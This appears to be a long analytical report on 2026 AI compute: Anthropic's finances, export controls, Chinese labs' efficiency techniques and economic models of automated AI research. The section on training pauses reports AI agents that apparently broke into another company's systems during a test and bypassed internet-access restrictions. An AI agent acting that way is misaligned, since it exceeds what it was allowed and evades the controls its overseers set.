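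Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public offering's roughly $79 billion and the suppliers' $26 billion bring the total to about $237 billion. That is more than three times what Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027, but about a quarter of its total commitments.

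This supports Epoch AI's view that financing won't be the first limit on compute, at least for Anthropic. Financing is tighter for other companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, and smaller cloud companies face rising interest on tens of billions of dollars of debt.

In April, Axios reported that investors preferred Anthropic's restraint to OpenAI's heavy spending. Since then, demand has mostly benefited the company that bought more compute. But contracts signed in 2026 mostly cover later years, and a laboratory that orders compute for 2028 based on 2026 growth could still end up with far too much.

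### Training pauses for safety

In August and September 2026 the laboratories also stopped some training for safety reasons, not for lack of compute. OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

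OpenAI's August pause has ended. The company doesn't appear to have publicly announced an end to its September pause, but some of the work that pause covered had probably resumed by mid-November, because Epoch AI had by then tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks. OpenAI may have trained that model before the pause, so the test doesn't show that training had resumed.

A pause in training and a chip shortage can both delay new models and slow the growth of training compute, so a slowdown in late 2026 would not by itself be evidence that hardware was scarce. Chip rental prices could help distinguish the two, because a shortage pushes them up, while a long pause frees chips for customers and should push them down. The two overlapped at Anthropic, which paused some training in the same quarter in which it paid extra for $5.0 billion of short-term compute.

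More pauses are possible. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and after the share sale he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make sure its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do.

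Long contracts make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or almost $200 million a day. If it paused training runs, it could use the chips to serve customers as long as it had more demand than it could already serve, but if demand was weak, it would have to pay for many idle chips.

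## How Chinese laboratories work with less compute

At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned about as much AI compute as Anthropic alone was using. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they had just over 5% of the world's total, or a little more than 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and that their share had been falling. Yet the best Chinese models of 2026 were only months behind the best American ones. This makes China the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether efficiency can replace compute, though an imperfect one.

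### What the 5% leaves out

The count covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by companies based in mainland China, but leaves out smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist, two researchers whom Epoch AI cites, estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, which would add roughly a tenth to the Chinese total. Smuggling continued in 2025, but Epoch AI doubts that it involved the millions of chips needed to catch up with the US hyperscalers.

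Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is probably a bigger omission. Nobody has published a good estimate of it, but a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), offers a hint. Jefferies thought new US limits on such rentals might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data centre revenue in 2027. At the B200's price per unit of compute, that would buy 3.0 to 4.2 million H100-equivalents, several times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The figure for Chinese renters is probably lower, because the limits also affect other customers in five countries and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking equipment.

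On the other hand, the 5% figure may overstate China's share, because Epoch AI counts each chip at its theoretical peak speed, and Huawei's chips may fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do. The figure also doesn't match the earlier breakdown by country, in which China has about 10% of the compute sold since 2022. But even 10% would be less than half of what Google owns.

### Export controls from both sides

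The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules and began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese buyers could get at most half as many chips as US customers bought for domestic use, and the United States charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through it on their way to China.

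Few Nvidia H200 chips reached mainland China. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

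Those 600,000 chips would have raised Chinese companies' end-of-2025 compute by more than half. Part of the shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, because it wants its technology companies to buy domestic chips. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

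A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted rented compute with a new rule. Its export-control bureau said the rule should stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so companies may still be able to exceed it by renting from several unconnected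 sites.

The rule covers more than its threshold suggests. It applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to firms that train models on their behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But operators have 90 days to get licences for existing arrangements, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommendation systems. The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and that it had backed a bill in Congress to change that.

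It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models, and the policy could change again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The total supply is small, however. Huawei doesn't publish its output, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even if each counted as one H100-equivalent, that would be under 2% of the 33 million H100-equivalents the world would buy in 2026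 at recent growth rates.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how fast this can grow. The United States tightened controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024, and as of late November 2026 no Chinese company made HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Huawei sells chips with HBM that carries Huawei's own brand names, but it hasn't said who makes the memory. Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to anonymous sources in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

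Huawei's most advanced card, the Ascend 950DT, is expensive for the computing power it provides. Huawei raised its indicated price by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), which is the same as Epoch AI's price for a B200. But the speed Huawei has announced for the card, about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, is only half that of an H100. A Chinese buyer would therefore pay around $74,000 for the computing power of one H100, five times the $14,600 it costs with B200s.

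Electricity is a much smaller problem than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A million H100-equivalents at 1,450 watts each need about 1.5 GW. Huawei's chips use more power for the same work, but even at three times that rate the total would be under 5 GW. China's National Energy Administration reported that the country's generating capacity grew by more than 400 GW in 2024 alone. Much of that was wind and solar, which don't run all the time, and data centres still need a connection. But China's willingness to use power-hungry chips also suggests that it isn't short of power. It can add 5 GW fairly easily, while no Chinese company can yet add HBM at that scale at any price.

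### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek drew wide attention to the case for efficiency. Its technical report on the model V3, published in December 2024, said that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.576 million.

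DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. Buying the cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost about $50 million at the H100's price of $25,000 each. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the research behind V3 cost $25 million to $45 million.

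The run was cheap mostly because of V3's design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. If every token had used all 671 billion, the run would have needed 18 times the compute and cost about $100 million. The chips themselves ran at an ordinary speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training phase, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is close to the 30% in the earlier training example, even though DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

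### Bigger models, with few active parameters

Later Chinese models kept this design and made it larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its next generation of models, describes a main model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. *Kimi K2* (2025) covers Moonshot's first trillion-parameter model. Moonshot announced the successor, K3, in July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of parameters K3 uses per token. The table also includes GLM-5, Z.ai's 2026 model, using the company's figures. The last column applies the 6ND formula, which ignores attention and post-training.

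| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion (3.2%) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion (5.4%) | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
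| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | – | – |

If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much as K2's. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times as much as V4-Pro's, although the Grok estimate includes post-training.

V4-Flash is the clearest sign of better methods. In DeepSeek's internal tests, its base version beat the base version of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. It used about three-quarters of V3's training compute and had about a third as many active parameters.

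K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. A model this sparse is hard to train because some experts may receive far too many tokens while others learn almost nothing. Moonshot balances the load among experts using the distribution of the scores that match tokens to experts. Kimi (2026) claims that the new design, together with better data and training recipes, makes K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. The two models came out a year apart, so the claimed gain is close to the 2.8x a year that researchers found for earlier progress in language models. However, the figure summarizes the company's own tests, which the announcement doesn't describe.

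Sparse experts don't save memory, and China is short of HBM, which helps explain why Chinese laboratories have worked so hard on the methods below.

### Reading less of a long text

Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. In a context of a million tokens, this takes more arithmetic than the rest of the model, and the KV cache becomes very large. DeepSeek-V4 uses two kinds of layers to avoid most of this work.

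The first kind, compressed sparse attention, merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. A lightweight component called an indexer scores the merged entries for relevance, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. With a million tokens, groups of 4 and a limit of 1,000 entries (illustrative numbers), the indexer would score 250,000 entries and the model would attend to 1,000. The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges much larger groups, and the model attends to all the merged entries. With groups of 100, the same million tokens would leave 10,000 entries to attend to. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since those usually matter most.

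According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 did and 10% of the cache, even though it uses more parameters for each token. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's arithmetic and 7% of its cache. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention accounts for less of the work. The indexer's work still grows with the length of the text, but DeepSeek uses 4-bit numbers to reduce the computation it requires.

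In Moonshot's K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for each token. Only the other 24 store a cache that grows with the text, so the cache takes up about a quarter of the space it would if every layer kept one. A running summary can lose details, which is presumably why Moonshot kept some layers that can look back at the whole text.

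### Smaller numbers and weaker links

Both laboratories store most of their models' parameters in 4 bits. They simulate the rounding during post-training so that the model adapts to it and loses less accuracy. V4-Pro's parameters fit on six H200s instead of the twelve they would fill if all were stored in 8 bits. The change saves memory but does not speed up arithmetic on current chips, which multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek says that future hardware could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

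Sparse experts also depend on fast links between chips. In each layer, the chips send tokens to their experts, do two rounds of calculation and send the results back. Export controls have often left Chinese laboratories with slower links, so DeepSeek looked for ways to have the chips communicate and calculate at the same time. It divides the experts into small groups it calls waves. While one wave calculates, the next receives its tokens and the previous one returns its results.

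Suppose calculation takes 6 milliseconds and communication takes 4. They take 10 milliseconds if run one after the other, but 6 if they overlap perfectly, a speed-up of 1.67x. As long as communication takes less time than calculation, the speed-up cannot exceed 2x. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.50x to 1.73x for ordinary inference and up to 1.96x in the most favourable cases, in tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

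The report also works out how fast a link needs to be. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro does 6 × h × d operations and moves 3 × h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d, the expert's internal width, is 3,072. Communication therefore stays hidden as long as

chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second needs a link of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster link would add little. Export-grade chips therefore lose little performance from restrictions on link speed, though restrictions on arithmetic or memory still reduce it.

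### How far behind they are

Stewart reports Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails by three to six months on reasoning benchmarks. The open-weight lag is a fair approximation for Chinese laboratories because they released the strongest open-weight models of 2026, though some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are not Chinese.

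The length of the lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points on its index. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap would mean a lag of nearly seven months rather than four. Both results can be right because the frontier rises in jumps. A new closed model can open a large gap in points even though the best closed models may have been at the open models' level only a short time before.

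A lag in months is an even less reliable measure of compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12x a year, as in the first example, a frontier model has 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as much of it as a model four months behind. At the growth rate of about 26x a year implied by the work of Ho and colleagues, the ratio is 3.0. Both ratios are far smaller than the 50-fold difference in training compute between Grok 4 and V4-Pro.

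Dividing 50 by 3 doesn't show that DeepSeek's methods are 17 times as efficient as American ones, because Grok 4 came out in 2025 and its developers couldn't use methods that were common a year later. DeepSeek also had the follower's advantage of knowing which abilities were within reach. A follower that copies each advance after four months will stay four months behind, however efficient it is. The lag would grow only if copying became harder or a new advance needed more compute than the follower had.

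A constant gap in capability can appear to change when measured in months. The 8-point gap equals seven months of progress while the index rises 14 points a year, but it would equal a full year if the frontier slowed to 8 points a year.

### Why the lag is so short

The technical reports show that good engineering is part of the explanation, but not that US laboratories lack the same methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their designs secret and also have strong reasons to save compute. K3's price doesn't suggest an unusual advantage either. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model based on V3, was famously cheap, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute for its American rivals. K3's price may reflect a shortage of chips as much as cost, because a company in that position has little reason to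 attract more customers than it can serve.

Published methods probably matter at least as much. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that determines how to change the parameters) that an American researcher proposed and Moonshot adapted to large models. K3's 24 full-attention layers use a version of the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, and GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each laboratory therefore benefits from experiments that others paid for. US laboratories can read the same reports, so openness helps the Chinese companies keep up with one another but gives them no lasting lead over anyone else.

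The most disputed explanation is distillation from US models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is a competitor and favours strict export controls, and outsiders can't check its figures. If they are right, and an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the total was about 32 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Distillation on that scale can't have replaced pre-training. It could still have been very useful in post-training, where a few good examples of an agent repairing a program help more than a large number of web pages, and a laboratory needs a lot of compute to make such examples itself.

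DeepSeek openly uses another form of distillation. It trains separate specialist versions of V4 for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains a single model to imitate all of them. This transfers skills that DeepSeek's own models already have, so it doesn't explain how those models got them.

The choice of benchmarks and the way they are run may make the lag look shorter than it is. On several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 with its own agent software and took rivals' scores from elsewhere. On another, it ran both K3 and Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's agent software, but Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot admits may have lowered Fable 5's score. However, independent tests also put K3 near the frontier. It came second to Fable 5 on an Artificial Analysis test of office work. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable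 gap in user experience".

Kimi did worse on a less familiar test. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play a timed version of the board game Risk, with two copies of Kimi against two copies of an older US model. Kimi was about level with GPT-4.1 and somewhat below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out 10 to 13 months before Kimi K2.6. That would be a lag of about a year. But a timed game puts slow models at a disadvantage, and GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models in the same environment, so the ranking is weak evidence of general ability. It does show that a lag of four months on standard benchmarks needn't hold for tasks that developers haven't prepared for.

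These explanations are compatible, and no published experiment separates their effects. The evidence is strongest for shared methods and careful engineering, because anyone can read the reports and download the models. Estimates of how much distillation contributes are mostly guesswork.

### What they do when they can get more

Chinese developers don't describe efficiency as a substitute for compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than its closed competitors, and said it planned to use more. It then trained V4-Pro with about three times the compute of V3. The new US rule lets a foreign data centre provide at most 758 H100s without a licence. On that many chips,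 training V3 would take five months and training V4-Pro about fifteen.

The largest companies have been buying whatever chips they can. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent obtained US approval for more than 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Iluvatar CoreX, a small Chinese chipmaker, also doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026 and gave up some it had meant to keep. Companies would hardly pay rising prices for chips this far behind Nvidia's if they thought better methods could make up for missing hardware.

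Moonshot has made similar choices. If K3 really is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, Moonshot could have matched K2 with 40% of the compute. Instead, it built a model that uses more than three times as many parameters for each token.

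## Whether research on efficiency itself needs compute

Moonshot and DeepSeek needed chips to run the experiments behind their more efficient methods. Researchers disagree about how much this need for chips limits progress. If better methods come mainly from thought, a laboratory that is short of chips could hire more people or have AI systems do the research, and progress could stay fast on fixed hardware. If they come mainly from large experiments, a shortage of compute slows efficiency gains as well. Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments, but this doesn't show how much progress would slow if they ran fewer.

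### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe the problem with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the resulting research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is labour, human or automated. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

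The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. At σ = 0, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

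Take equal weights (γ = 0.5), and let both inputs start at 1. If labour grows 100-fold on fixed compute and σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and

F = 1 ÷ (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.0

If σ is 2, the exponent is one-half, and

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

| Labour | Compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 1x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |
| 1x | 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
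| 100x | 10x | 18x | 32x | 43x |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double output on fixed compute. Automated researchers would then make extra compute far more valuable. Ten times the compute raises output 1.8x with today's labour, but about 9x once labour has grown 100-fold. If the elasticity is 2, the same growth in labour reduces the gain from ten times the compute from 4.3x to 1.4x.

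The pace of progress also depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu assume that

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the level of algorithmic efficiency and θ is a constant. The harder new ideas become to find, the lower φ is. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating as long as φ + λ is above 1, which is possible according to earlier research. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

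### Estimates from laboratory data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their use of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper and wages rose. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

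An example with round numbers shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. The elasticity is then log 100 ÷ log 10, or 2. But suppose the largest training runs also grew 1,000-fold over the same period. An experiment of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and laboratories can run only a tenth as many per employee, so the elasticity is log 10 ÷ log 100, or 0.5.

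The choice therefore depends on whether a researcher needs a certain amount of compute or a certain number of near-frontier experiments. The baseline has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

Neither estimate is reliable. The baseline falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020. It falls to 0.89, which would make the two inputs mild complements, if Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The estimate based on experiments stays near or below zero in every check, but it has a more serious flaw, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run the same every year, and they admit that the estimate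 "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest that laboratories randomly give some teams more compute and others more labour, possibly using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

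### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Researchers don't have to test ideas at full size, but this alone doesn't overturn the pessimistic estimate. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result of a full one, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their equations, but a fixed ratio doesn't change their conclusion, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs only once, while automated labour can go on growing. For the number of experiments to keep up with that labour, researchers would have to learn to predict large runs from smaller and smaller ones.

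Small runs can also mislead, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. This matters less if the better method is already better at small scale. The transformer beat the older LSTM even in small tests, so a laboratory with few chips would have chosen correctly without knowing how large the advantage would become. Methods that show almost no benefit until a model reaches a certain size, which may include reinforcement learning, are harder to find with small runs.

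Researchers could also save compute by choosing their experiments more carefully. If one in ten leads to an improvement, perfect judgement would save nine-tenths of the compute, but researchers would still have to run the one that works. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help make these choices. In its own comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But good judgement relies on past results, and there are none for a method at a scale nobody has tried.

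Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Any further improvement in methods adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

They also give the best reply to it, which is that developers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed hardware, they would look for other methods, as university researchers already do. The Chinese laboratories' work on compressed attention and slow links fits this idea, since it dealt with the limits of their hardware. Progress on small models has also been fast. Cunningham and colleagues say that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026,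 or about 2.5x a year. This result is good evidence that small runs can keep getting more efficient, though laboratories with much larger clusters may have discovered some of the methods. It doesn't show that the frontier would have advanced as quickly without those clusters.

### Improvements that are cheap to test

Some efficiency research needs very little compute. An engineer can quickly test a faster inference program on a few chips, whereas testing a new model architecture may require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where checking the result takes few resources. The inference savings described earlier should therefore continue even if compute for experiments is scarce.

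But many of these improvements have low ceilings. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. A similar limit applies when agents can improve only part of a system. If two processes each take half the compute of a training run and agents cut one process's compute to zero, the run becomes only twice as efficient.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured how far agents get on a cheap problem, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to interviews with contributors, each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of inference and experiments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks only the apples it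 can reach.

The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may do better. But NanoGPT experiments are small, so the agents probably stalled because they ran out of good ideas. Automated research can therefore stall even when it has enough compute.

### What automated research has achieved so far

AI systems already do a large part of the work at the leading laboratories, by the companies' own account. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August.

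Claude's 26% share of the work does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

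OpenAI says that in September it reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Humans had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

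Even if an agent's workday were as good as a person's, total labour would have grown only 4.1-fold. With equal weights and fixed compute, the production function then gives 1.6 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.3 times at an elasticity of 2. These results are too close to distinguish with current data. OpenAI's experimenters ran more experiments each in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the assumption of fixed compute doesn't hold there.

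All these figures are self-reported, and staff surveys are especially weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and criticised its sample size, the framing of its questions and the conclusions Anthropic drew from it.

Outside measurements show no lasting acceleration yet. If automation had doubled the pace of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index should have started rising about twice as fast, but it has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. This is only an early check, because agents led almost none of Anthropic's research until February 2026, and their work takes time to reach a released model.

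### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

AI that improves AI research creates a feedback loop, in which better models find better methods, and those methods produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or more people:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

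They measure capability with the Epoch index. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. This means that 1% more research effort eventually makes methods about 1% more efficient, which they estimate raises the index by 0.065 points. For each one-point rise in the index to lead to another, it must therefore increase research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065). If the increase is smaller, each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

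To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only human tasks, while research needs compute as well. If the true gain was twofold, the increase was about 4% per point.

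The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites a higher estimate in which efficiency improves 10x a year instead of 3x. With the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. If research inputs had grown 5x a year and efficiency 3x, the threshold would rise to about 23%. METR, where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

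The 0.065 figure also depends on treating better methods and more compute as interchangeable. If the best methods work only in larger runs, they raise the index by less on fixed hardware, and the threshold goes up. The calculation holds compute fixed, but in practice developers can use revenue from better models to buy more chips. That process is slow while memory factories take years to build.

### Automated researchers need chips too

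Unlike human researchers, AI agents run on compute, the same scarce resource that experiments use. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of automated researchers equals the compute available for inference, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and divided by the compute needed to run one.

Suppose a laboratory with fixed compute gives half of it to agents, which provide 100 times its former labour, and keeps half for experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, its research output is

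1 ÷ (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.0

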